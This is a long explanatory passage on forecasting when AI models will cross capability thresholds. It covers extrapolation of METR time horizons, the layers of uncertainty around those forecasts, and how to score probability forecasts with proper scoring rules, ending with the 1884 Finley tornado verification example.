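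months left = D × log₂(threshold horizon / current horizon)

Going from 8 hours to 167 hours takes log₂(20.9), or 4.38, doublings. The threshold is 17.5 months away if the doubling time is 4 months and 30.7 months away if it is 7 months. A twofold error in measuring the current horizon moves the date by one doubling time. If the horizon is really 16 hours, the threshold is 4 or 7 months closer.

Forecasters can start the calculation from the newest model or from the height of the trend line. The trend line is usually safer, because it averages the measurement error over many models. Both methods date models by their release, though. If a company finishes its models three months before releasing them, a model inside the company crosses the threshold three months before the calculated date.

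The word "month" also needs a definition. A working month is 167 hours and a calendar month is about 730. Going from the first to the second takes another 2.1 doublings, or 9 to 15 months at these doubling times.

### What the error bars cover

METR computes its intervals by bootstrapping. A program draws tasks at random from METR's collection, allowing repeats, then draws runs from within those tasks and redoes the whole analysis. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. The interval covers only some of the ways a threshold date can be wrong.

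| Layer of uncertainty | What could have been different | Does the usual bootstrap cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run noise | The model passes a task on one attempt and fails on the next | Yes |
| Choice of tasks | METR could have picked other tasks | Only for tasks like those already in the collection |
| Human baselines | Other people, or other rules for averaging their times | No |
| Trend slope | Errors in the horizons, or a different period for the trend | The errors, but not the choice of period |
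| Shape of the curve | Growth that speeds up or levels off | No |
| Inputs and training methods | Slower growth in compute, or AI that speeds up research | No |
| Gap between test and threat | The test is easier or harder than the danger it stands for | No |

Run-to-run noise is the smallest source of uncertainty, but only if the analysis accounts for the tendency of repeated runs on the same task to agree. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They found that 83% of the sets of runs were unanimous, all passes or all fails, compared with the roughly 60% expected if every run were an independent draw with a probability set by the task's length. METR reports a similar pattern for GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. It always passed about a third of them, always failed another third and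 was inconsistent on the rest.

Six runs of the same task therefore provide much less information than six independent results would. If the correlation between runs were 0.5, the formula for grouped questions would make six runs equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. An interval that treats every run as independent is too narrow. METR's bootstrap avoids this by resampling whole tasks.

### Too few long tasks

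The choice of tasks matters much more, because METR has few long ones. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) counted only 14 tasks of 1 to 4 hours in the original collection. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed almost 60% of the runs on tasks of 1 to 2 hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task of 2 to 4 hours, which pulled the curve down.

The problem gets worse as models approach the top of the collection. Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's main authors, explained for METR that the error bars used to be about a factor of two each way. For Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa could not say whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval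 from 5.3 to 66 hours.

A forecaster who starts from Opus 4.6 and assumes a 4-month doubling time would put the 167-hour threshold 15 months after the model's release. Starting from the low end of the interval gives 20 months, and starting from the high end gives 5. Analysis choices also matter more when data are sparse. METR (2026) reported that fixing one statistical mistake had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling, with less effect on older models.

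In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In the example, only the first of the 4.38 doublings falls below that limit. Above 16 hours, the forecast depends on the assumption that longer tasks get harder at the same rate as shorter ones.

Nguyen and Fithian's main result gives a reason to doubt this. METR's success curve assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, replacing log₂ t in the formula with a flexible rising curve shared by all the systems. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 10-minute task was barely harder for AI than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both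 are tenfold jumps on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian's version predicted held-out results better than the straight-line version on all 12 of their measures, with most of the improvement coming from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two methods nearly agreed for the strongest systems, so the correction barely changes the starting point of a forecast made now. It also doesn't undermine the overall exponential trend, which they do not dispute. But there could be another flat stretch beyond a day, which models would pass through quickly, or a steep one, where progress measured in hours would seem to stall. Nobody can tell which from tasks shorter than a day.

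### METR's extension of November 2026

METR has since extended the measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original collection, along with more open-ended ones. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the results useful.

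Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the 167-hour threshold is 2.06 doublings away. Models would reach it about 7 months after the release of such a model at the recent rate, or about 14 months after at a 7-month doubling time.

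The 8-hour example is therefore out of date as a description of the best models, but its arithmetic still applies. Measurement error matters more now, because a twofold error is almost half of the distance from 40 hours to the threshold, compared with less than a quarter of the distance from 8 hours. Anyone combining the new results with those from version 1.1 also has to check that the two scales match, as with the earlier version change.

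### How long people really take

METR treats each task's human time as exact, though it typically comes from only a few attempts. Nobody produced a usable time for 29% of the tasks, so METR relied on an expert's estimate for those. Estimates are most common among the longest tasks, where they do the most harm. A statistician who works with METR wrote in early 2026 that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had been timed.

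Kwa lists several conventions that could reasonably have been different. Using an ordinary average instead of a geometric mean would raise the human times by about 25%. METR also leaves out failed attempts, although when someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than that. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that counting these failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

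ErnestScribbler also carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would have a larger effect, moving the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about 5 months at the faster rate and 8 months at the slower one.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, all the points on the chart move up or down together and the slope stays the same. An error that grows with task length, however, would distort the slope. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest engineers, the human times for those tasks would be too short, and recent progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for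 the data.

### Which period to fit

The slope depends on where the trend line starts. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August. At these rates, the 4.38 doublings in the example would take 30, 27 and 19 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a later analysis of METR's update, put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, so the same doublings would take 15 months.

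Fitting the trend over a long period includes more models but assumes that data from 2019 are still relevant. A short period reflects current methods, but it has few data points, so a burst of releases can look like a new trend. Bootstrapping doesn't capture this uncertainty because it keeps the period fixed. A forecaster can run the analysis with several starting dates and treat the starting date as another uncertain input.

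### Which curve to fit

METR fits a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means exponential growth. This fitted the data for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than linear growth in hours or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. METR also rejects an S-shaped trend, which would level off at a ceiling, because it has seen no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

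These are good reasons not to estimate a ceiling from the data, but they don't show that no ceiling exists. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four trajectory shapes to the version 1.1 results, using one statistical model for task difficulty and AI ability. All four fitted about equally well and had nearly the same estimated accuracy on unseen data, but they gave very different dates for a 50% horizon.

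| Trend in the logarithm of the horizon | One month: mean date (95% interval) | 125 years: mean date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential) | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law (free to speed up or slow down) | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
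| Saturating (levels off) | Almost never | Almost never |

The curves' mean dates are ten months apart for the one-month threshold and two and a half years apart for the 125-year threshold. Reporting only the straight line's interval gives a 14-month range for the one-month threshold, but the intervals from the three curves that reach it span 26 months in total. Moss adds that even these intervals are too narrow, because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

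Moss's dates appear to refer to a time horizon of one calendar month (730 hours) rather than one working month (167 hours). Moss's straight line has a doubling time of 4.3 months. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon in late 2025, it would reach 167 hours in about September 2027 and 730 hours in mid-2028, and only the mid-2028 date falls within Moss's interval.

METR's staff replied that data going back to 2019 would probably favour the straight line or a power law that bends only slightly. Moss refitted the curves to all the models and still could not tell which fitted best. Theory doesn't settle the question either. Kwa accepts that there is a good argument for eventual acceleration, since an AI that could do everything a person can would have no limit on its horizon. But in a well-known forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, changing only the assumed strength of that acceleration can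 move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

A threshold that requires 80% reliability needs a much wider range, because there is a separate dispute about how to estimate 80% horizons. Moss argued that METR's were about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty and the hard ones lower the average. METR's staff disagreed, saying that their curve already reflects this spread, and Moss withdrew part of the argument. For what was probably Opus 4.5, Moss's analysis gave an 80% horizon of about 5 minutes and METR's gave 42. The METR statistician's own model gave horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent systems. These three careful analyses of largely the same runs therefore differ by a factor of about 17, or four doublings.

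### If compute grows more slowly

A trend over time assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same pace. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the forecast depend on compute instead. They assume that a model's horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, and that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. If compute and horizons have both grown at constant rates, it follows that

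future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

So if compute grows half as fast, horizons take twice as long to double. In the example with a 4-month doubling time, suppose that compute growth halves after a year. The first 12 months bring three doublings and the remaining 1.38 take 8 months each, so the threshold arrives after 23 months instead of 17.5. With a 7-month doubling time, it arrives after 49 months instead of 31. The delay is longer in slower forecasts because more doublings remain when the slowdown begins.

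Whitfill and colleagues applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. The projected date for a one-month horizon at 50% success moved from 2029 to 2033, and the date at 80% success was seven years later than under the simple trend. They tested one assumption on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose members differ in compute but share their algorithms. Horizons rose with compute roughly as predicted, though the gains seemed to shrink at the highest levels of compute. Allowing for this lengthened the delay for a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

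Those forecasts are out of date. Models reached a horizon of about a working week in 2026, earlier than the date in either version. The paper's seven-month doubling time was too long, and companies' spending plans have changed since 2025. The formula is still useful with a newer starting point and compute forecast.

Its most debatable assumption is that compute, not human or AI labour, limits research. Including human researchers changes the result little, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers could have a much larger effect. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's November estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably caused most of the acceleration. A forecast that allows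 for slower compute growth should also allow for acceleration from AI labour.

### From the test to the threat

A threshold concerns a dangerous real-world capability, such as breaking into defended networks. METR's tasks, by contrast, come with full instructions, need no knowledge of a particular organisation and have answers that a program can check. When METR applied its method to visual computer use, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on its software tasks, a gap of five to seven doublings.

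The gap also appears in ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the horizons implied by benchmarks with what OpenAI reported about tasks its staff had given to models. At 80% success, the benchmark horizon was 33 times longer. Taken at face value, that difference is about five doublings, which would delay a threshold by 20 months at the faster rate and 35 months at the slower one.

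That delay may be too long for some threats. Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI capabilities because METR had not measured those models directly. Staff assignments also differ from attacks, since breaking into a computer is much easier to check than most research, and an attacker can fail many times and still succeed. However, retrying helps less than one would expect from the success rate, because models tend to fail the same task repeatedly. Without a trial on the threat itself, a forecaster has to estimate the gap by judgment, and should state that estimate separately so that readers can substitute their own.

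### Combining the layers

A simulation can produce the range by drawing a value for each uncertain input, calculating the date and repeating the process thousands of times. Adding up the worst cases gives a range that is too wide, because the errors are unlikely to all shift the date in the same direction.

1. Take one bootstrap repetition of METR's analysis, and keep its horizon and doubling time together, because errors in one affect the other.
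2. Multiply the horizon by a random factor for errors in the human baselines.
3. Pick the starting date of the trend at random from a list of reasonable ones.
4. Pick a curve shape, with a chosen probability for each.
5. Pick a path for compute growth and adjust the doubling time to match.
6. Record the date on which the horizon crosses the threshold, or record that it never does.

After 10,000 repetitions, the 1,000th and 9,000th dates in order mark the ends of an 80% prediction interval.

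A simplified version of the 8-hour example shows what each layer adds. The doubling time has an 80% chance of lying between 4 and 7 months. The current horizon has an 80% chance of lying between 4 and 16 hours. There is a 50% chance of steady exponential growth, a 25% chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and a 25% chance that compute growth halves after a year. These probabilities are judgements chosen for illustration.

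| Layers included | Earliest 10% (months) | Median (months) | Latest 10% (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | Before 18 | 23 | After 31 |
| Doubling time and current horizon | Before 16 | 23 | After 33 |
| Those two, curve shape and compute | Before 15 | 23 | After 39 |

The median hardly changes, but the 80% interval widens from 13 months to 24. Combining the extreme values of the doubling time and the current horizon would have given a range of 13.5 to 38 months, compared with 16 to 33 in the simulation.

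The probabilities assigned to the curves are the hardest part to defend. Forecasters can base them on how well each curve predicts results that were not used to fit it, using the scoring rules in the next section, but the predictions from Moss's four curves were too similar for this to help. Forecasters can instead publish the probabilities and show how changing them affects the dates. Moving another 25 percentage points from steady growth to acceleration brings every date in the last row forward by less than a month and a half. Dropping the compute slowdown and scaling up the other two probabilities in proportion cuts the late end from 39 months to 31. Readers who think a slowdown is impossible can therefore see how much of the range depends on it.

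A curve that levels off may never cross the threshold. If a curve that never crosses has a 10% probability, the 90th percentile has no date, and averaging the dates from the other curves would hide this. The simulation can instead give the probability of crossing by each date. If the last row of the table describes the other 90%, the probability of crossing within 39 months falls from 90% to 81%.

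## Scoring a probability forecast

If a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a model will cross a capability threshold within a year, and one does, the forecast was neither right nor wrong. A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number, which can be averaged over many forecasts. The number is usually a penalty, so lower is better.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described the problem such rules solve. Weather forecasters graded by their bureau were tempted to "hedge" because they could predict which forecast would get a good grade more easily than they could predict the weather. By the 1970s, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers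 were applying proper rules in meteorology, economics and psychology.

For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose Amy gives a 5% chance that a model will cross a threshold within a year, Ben gives 30%, and a model crosses it in month 10. Amy scores (0.05 − 1)², or 0.90, and Ben scores 0.49. If no model had crossed it, Amy would have scored 0.0025 and Ben 0.09. Brier's original formula also adds the squared error for "no", which doubles every score, so anyone comparing published scores has to check which version they use.

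The proof that the Brier score is proper is short. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (p − q)² is zero if the forecaster reports q and positive otherwise, so honest reporting is the only optimal strategy.

Absolute error, the plain distance between p and y, looks just as sensible. It gives Amy 0.95 and Ben 0.70. But its expected value is

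q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + (1 − 2q)p

If q is below 50%, the expected absolute error keeps falling as p falls, so the best report is zero. Ben, who believes the probability is 30%, expects an error of 0.42 if he reports 30% and 0.30 if he reports 0%. Under the Brier score, he expects 0.21 if he reports 30% and 0.30 if he reports 0%. A regulator who graded companies by absolute error would therefore encourage them to report a 30% chance of a dangerous ability as zero.

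Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, found a similar problem in 16,015 records of real air pressure forecasts. The forecasts were overconfident, with typical errors 1.55 times their spread. Gneiting and Raftery multiplied the spread by different factors to see which gave the best average score. Under four proper rules, the best factor was between 1.62 and 2.41, which made the forecasts less confident. Under two improper rules, the best factors were 0.05 and 0.02, which made the forecasts 20 and 50 times narrower.

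### Near-certain misses

The other common rule for yes-or-no questions is the logarithmic score, −ln(probability given to what happened). Amy scores −ln 0.05, or 3.00, and Ben scores 1.20. It is also strictly proper, because the expected score, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is lowest when p equals q. The logarithmic score differs from the Brier score mainly in how it scores forecasters who were nearly certain and wrong.

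| Probability given to an event that happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

If Amy had said 0.1% instead of 5%, the Brier score would have risen by only a tenth, but the logarithmic score would have more than doubled. This matters for governance because a company might prepare for a catastrophic ability if the forecast is 5% and ignore it if the forecast is 0.1%. However, a single 0% can ruin a forecaster's logarithmic record, even if it was a typing error. An evaluator can avoid this by accepting only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%, which caps the penalty at 6.91.

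The two rules can also rank forecasters differently. Suppose that models cross the threshold in 16% of cases like this one. Over many such cases, Amy's 5% would have the better average Brier score because it is closer to 16% than Ben's 30%, but Ben would have the better average logarithmic score. An evaluator who chose the rule after seeing the results could therefore choose the winner. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) argue in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* that forecasters should know the rule in advance whenever they are paid for their work.

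### Dates and benchmark values

A yes-or-no question treats a crossing in month 1 the same as one in month 12, and a crossing in month 13 as a "no". If forecasters give a full probability distribution for the date, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses all of it:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ t})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that a model crosses the threshold by date z, and t is the date of the actual crossing. The term 1{z ≥ t} is 0 before the crossing and 1 from then on. The integral adds up the Brier scores, across all dates, of the forecast that a model will have crossed by each date. The result is in units of time. If a forecaster names a single date, the CRPS is the time between that date and t, so an evaluator can compare a company that gives one date with a company that gives a distribution.

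Suppose Amy and Ben had given these probabilities, with straight lines between them:

- Amy: 0% by month 10, 5% by month 12, 10% by month 14, 90% by month 20 and 100% by month 24.
- Ben: 0% at the start, 10% by month 6, 30% by month 12, 50% by month 18, 90% by month 36 and 100% by month 48.

For a crossing in month 10, Amy's CRPS is 5.4 months and Ben's is 5.3. The scores are close because Ben gave the first year more probability than Amy did but also allowed for dates as late as month 48, and the CRPS counts late dates as much as early ones.

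Some forecasters give only a range. Gneiting and Raftery recommend the interval score for this. For a central prediction interval from l to u with a stated probability of 1 − α, the score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome missed the interval)

For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each month by which the outcome misses the interval adds 10 points to the score. Amy's interval, from month 14 to month 20, is 6 months wide and missed by 4 months, so Amy scores 46. Ben's runs from month 6 to month 36 and contains the outcome, so Ben scores its width, 30. If the crossing had come in month 12, Amy would have scored 26 and beaten Ben despite missing, since a narrow interval that just misses can be more useful than a very wide one that contains the outcome.

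Checking only whether intervals contain the outcome would reward Ben for giving a range from tomorrow to 2100. Checking average width as well doesn't fully solve the problem. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts of a quantity that was much harder to predict at some times than at others. Two methods produced 95% intervals that contained the outcome about 95% of the time. One method's intervals were narrower on average (3.79 against 4.00), but its interval score was worse (10.64 against 9.55) because its intervals shrank to a single point when the uncertainty was greatest.

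The CRPS also works for benchmark scores and gives a result in percentage points. For a continuous distribution, the logarithmic score can use the probability density at the outcome, but it gives no credit for high probabilities on values close to the outcome. Forecasters can also exploit it when only certain results are possible. On a test of 500 tasks, every score is a multiple of 0.2 percentage points, so a forecaster could concentrate density in narrow spikes at those values. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a forecasting competition in 2005.

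| What the forecast gives | Suitable rule | Points to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of crossing a threshold by a date | Brier or logarithmic | Choose logarithmic if near-certain misses are the main worry |
| Distribution for the threshold date | CRPS | Early and late dates count equally unless weighted |
| Range for a date or a benchmark value | Interval score | The stated probability sets the penalty for a miss |
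| Distribution for a benchmark value | CRPS | Score time horizons in doublings, or errors on the longest ones will dominate |
| A single date | Absolute error | Ask for the median, which is the best answer under this rule |

Although absolute error is an improper score for a probability, it is suitable for a single date because forecasters minimise their expected error in months by giving the median of their distribution.

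### The probability at which a regulator acts

An average score covers many possible uses of a forecast, but a regulator may have only one. Suppose a set of safeguards costs €10 million and would prevent a loss of €100 million if a model crossed the threshold. The safeguards are worth building if the probability of a crossing is above 10%, the ratio of cost to loss. The elementary score, which Ehm and colleagues describe, measures how much a forecast would cost someone who acts at such a ratio, θ:

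- θ if the forecast was above θ and the event didn't happen (the safeguards were unnecessary);
- 1 − θ if the forecast was θ or lower and the event happened (the safeguards were missing);
- 0 otherwise.

With θ at 10%, a regulator relying on Amy's 5% forecast doesn't act, and the score is 0.90. A regulator relying on Ben's 30% forecast acts, and the score is 0. If θ were 3% or 40%, the two forecasts would lead to the same decision and get the same score.

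The Brier score is twice the average of the elementary scores over all values of θ from 0 to 1, so it gives a regulator who acts at 1% the same weight as one who acts at 50%. The logarithmic score weights each θ by 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which gives 1% about 25 times the weight of 50%. This is another reason to prefer the logarithmic score for catastrophic risks, where acting on a low probability can make sense.

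A Murphy diagram plots each forecaster's average elementary score against θ, the probability above which the regulator acts. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster does at least as well under every proper scoring rule. If the curves cross, the better forecaster depends on θ. Suppose Amy gives 5% and Ben gives 30% on each of ten questions, and models cross the capability threshold in two of them. Ben scores better when θ is between 5% and 20%, and Amy scores better when it is between 20% and 30%.

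| Regulator acts above | Amy's average | Ben's average |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 25% | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Ben has a slightly better average Brier score, 0.17 against 0.18. But a regulator who acts at 25% would have done better with Amy, because Ben's forecasts would have led to eight unnecessary sets of safeguards.

Crossing curves are common. Ehm and colleagues compared ten artificial forecasters on 21 events, and one was at least as good as the other at every θ in only three of the 45 pairs. With real recession forecasts over 186 quarters, a survey of professional forecasters beat a statistical model at every θ, though the difference was clear only at low θ. Elementary scores at a single θ are also noisy. Nguyen and Fithian averaged them over a band of 10 percentage points when comparing estimates of METR's time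 horizons.

### Giving more weight to early dates

A threshold-weighted CRPS concentrates on part of the range without making the score improper:

∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{z ≥ t})² dz

The weight w(z) is larger for the dates or values that matter more, and the evaluator must choose it before the outcome is known. If safeguards take a year to build, the most harmful surprise is a crossing within the first year. Setting the weight to 1 for the first 12 months and 0 afterwards gives Amy a score of 1.9 months and Ben 1.2. This separates two forecasts that almost tied under the ordinary CRPS.

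For capability levels, the same method can put more weight on the dangerous end of a scale, such as time horizons above 167 hours. In simulations, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (*Forecaster's Dilemma*, 2015) found that weighted scores were often no better than unweighted ones at identifying the better forecast, and could be misleading if few or no outcomes fell in the weighted range. If none do, the forecaster who gave that range the least probability scores best. If no model had crossed the threshold in the first year, Amy would have scored almost zero and Ben 0.28. A complacent forecaster can therefore have the better score for years before a rare event happens, so the evaluator should publish the unweighted score as well.

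### Scoring only the dramatic cases

After a shock, people look for whoever predicted it. Suppose a third forecaster, Cal, had given 90% on all ten questions. Cal's Brier score would be 0.01 on the two questions where a model crossed the threshold, far better than Ben's 0.49, but 0.65 on all ten, far worse than Ben's 0.17.

Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. They simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared an ideal forecast with an "extremist" one that was always too high by two and a half standard deviations of the outcomes. Across all outcomes, the ideal forecast had a CRPS of 0.46 and the extremist one 2.05. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist forecast scored better, with 0.79 against 0.96 for the ideal one. When they scored real forecasts of US inflation only in quarters when inflation was high, all four of their models seemed to predict inflation better a year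 ahead than in the current quarter.

Selecting cases by outcome makes a proper scoring rule improper. If an evaluator scores only the questions that resolve as "yes", forecasters get the best score by always saying 100%. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that exaggeration then carries no risk, because nobody checks the forecast unless the disaster happens. Forecasters may also fear punishment for failing to warn. An Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, and their acquittal became final in 2015.

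The solution is to score every forecast, including those about thresholds that no model crossed. An evaluator who wants to study alarming forecasts can select them by forecast probability, for example all those above 20%, because forecasters set that probability before anyone knew the outcome.

### Forecasts whose date has not arrived

The same bias can arise by accident with long-range questions. If a question asks whether a model will cross a threshold by the end of 2030, it can be settled as "yes" at any time but as "no" only at the deadline. An evaluator who scored the settled questions in 2027 would be scoring only the ones that came true. Evaluators should therefore add yes-or-no questions to the record at their deadline, even if the answer is known earlier.

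Forecasters can be scored sooner on questions about the near future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, because nobody can yet check forecasts of general AI directly. However, it calls extending such methods to long-range questions an open problem, so a good short-range record is limited evidence about the accuracy of a forecast for 2035.

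A distribution for the threshold date can also be scored before any model crosses. Medical researchers face a similar problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive, which statisticians call right-censoring. The right-censored logarithmic score is

- −ln f(t) if a model crossed on date t, where f is the forecast's probability density;
- −ln S(c) if no model had crossed by the review date c, where S(c) is the forecast probability of a crossing after c.

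Suppose that no model had crossed in month 10 after all.

| No crossing by | Amy | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Month 18 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Month 24 | Infinite | 1.00 |

Amy scores better at first because Amy's forecast gave less probability to early dates. Ben is ahead by month 18, and at month 24 Amy's penalty is infinite because Amy's forecast ruled out any later date. These scores are provisional, since a crossing the next day would change them. Forecasters should also be compared on the same questions, because some questions are harder than others and the value of a probability density depends on whether dates are measured in days or months.

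*Countdown Regression* (2018) proposed a version of the CRPS for unfinished cases and described it as proper, but *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) showed that it was not. The 2018 version scores the probability placed on late dates only if the event has already happened, and that probability then always counts against the forecaster. Forecasters can therefore improve their scores by putting no probability on late dates. The 2021 paper showed that the right-censored logarithmic score was proper, and *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) also found it strictly proper, under its own definition.

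*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, 2026) proposes a correction in which the evaluator scores what the forecast implies about the data that will be visible at the review date. If that date is fixed in advance, the evaluator adds up the Brier scores only for dates up to the review, whether or not a model has crossed. At a 12-month review, this gives Amy and Ben the same 1.9 and 1.2 months as the weighted score did.

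All of these methods assume that the time when observation ends gives no extra information about when the event would have happened. This assumption can fail for AI benchmarks. If a testing body withdraws a benchmark because models are close to its ceiling, observation ends just when a crossing is likely. Treating the affected forecasts as ordinary unfinished cases would give anyone who predicted slow progress too good a score.

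### Several questions settled by one release

One strong model can settle questions about many benchmarks on the same day, so a forecaster's scores on those questions may not be independent. Suppose four model releases settle five questions each, and the differences between Amy's and Ben's scores have a correlation of 0.8 within each release. By the formula for grouped test questions, the twenty questions provide about as much information as five independent ones. The average scores are still valid, but the evidence that one forecaster is better is much weaker than it would be with twenty independent questions.

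The standard comparison is the Diebold–Mariano test, which Lerch and colleagues describe. It divides the average difference between two forecasters' scores by its standard error:

√n × (average difference) / σ

Here n is the number of forecasts, and σ² is the variance of the differences plus twice the covariances between forecasts that overlap in time. If forecasters predict one year ahead every month, each forecast overlaps with the next eleven, so the evaluator has to include eleven covariances.

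With only a few major releases, nobody can estimate that many covariances well. A simpler method is to average the score differences within each release and treat each average as one observation. Nguyen and Fithian did something similar with METR's 228 tasks, calculating their error bars from 79 families of related tasks. The same caution applies to questions that rely on the same testing body, as most of the measurements in Costa's audit did, because one error by that body could lead to several questions being resolved incorrectly.

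Related questions also create a problem for forecasting contests. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if forecasters want the best average score. If there is one prize and a single release will settle most of the questions, a contestant may have a better chance of winning by giving extreme answers to all of them. Paying each forecaster according to their own score, regardless of rank, removes this incentive to gamble. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns more generally that common measures can fail to encourage good forecasting.

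Even a long record may not show which of two forecasters is better. Ehm and colleagues compared two surveys' inflation forecasts over 129 quarters, more than 32 years, and the confidence bands for the difference in scores included zero at every value of θ.

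## Checking calibration and skill as weather services do

In the spring of 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast twice a day whether tornadoes would occur in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. His results, published that year, showed that 96.6% of his forecasts were right. Two months after they were published, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. The dispute, which Murphy (1996) recounts in *The Finley Affair*, produced several measures that weather services still use.

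| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct negatives) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's 96.6% is (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, and nearly all of it comes from quiet days that anyone could have predicted. Other ratios from the same table are more informative:

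- The hit rate is the share of tornadoes that he forecast, 28/51, or 55%.
- The false alarm ratio is the share of his tornado forecasts that were wrong, 72/100, or 72%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of tornado-free cases in which he forecast a tornado, 72/2,752, or 2.6%.

The last two have confusingly similar names, and a forecaster who wants to look good will quote the 2.6%.

Gilbert also worked out how many hits Finley could have got by luck. Finley forecast tornadoes 100 times, and they occurred in 51 of 2,803 cases, so random forecasts would have scored 100 × 51 / 2,803, or 1.8 hits. Gilbert's skill score removes these from the hits and from the total number of cases in which a tornado was forecast or observed:

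(28 − 1.8) / (28 + 72 + 23 − 1.8) = 0.22

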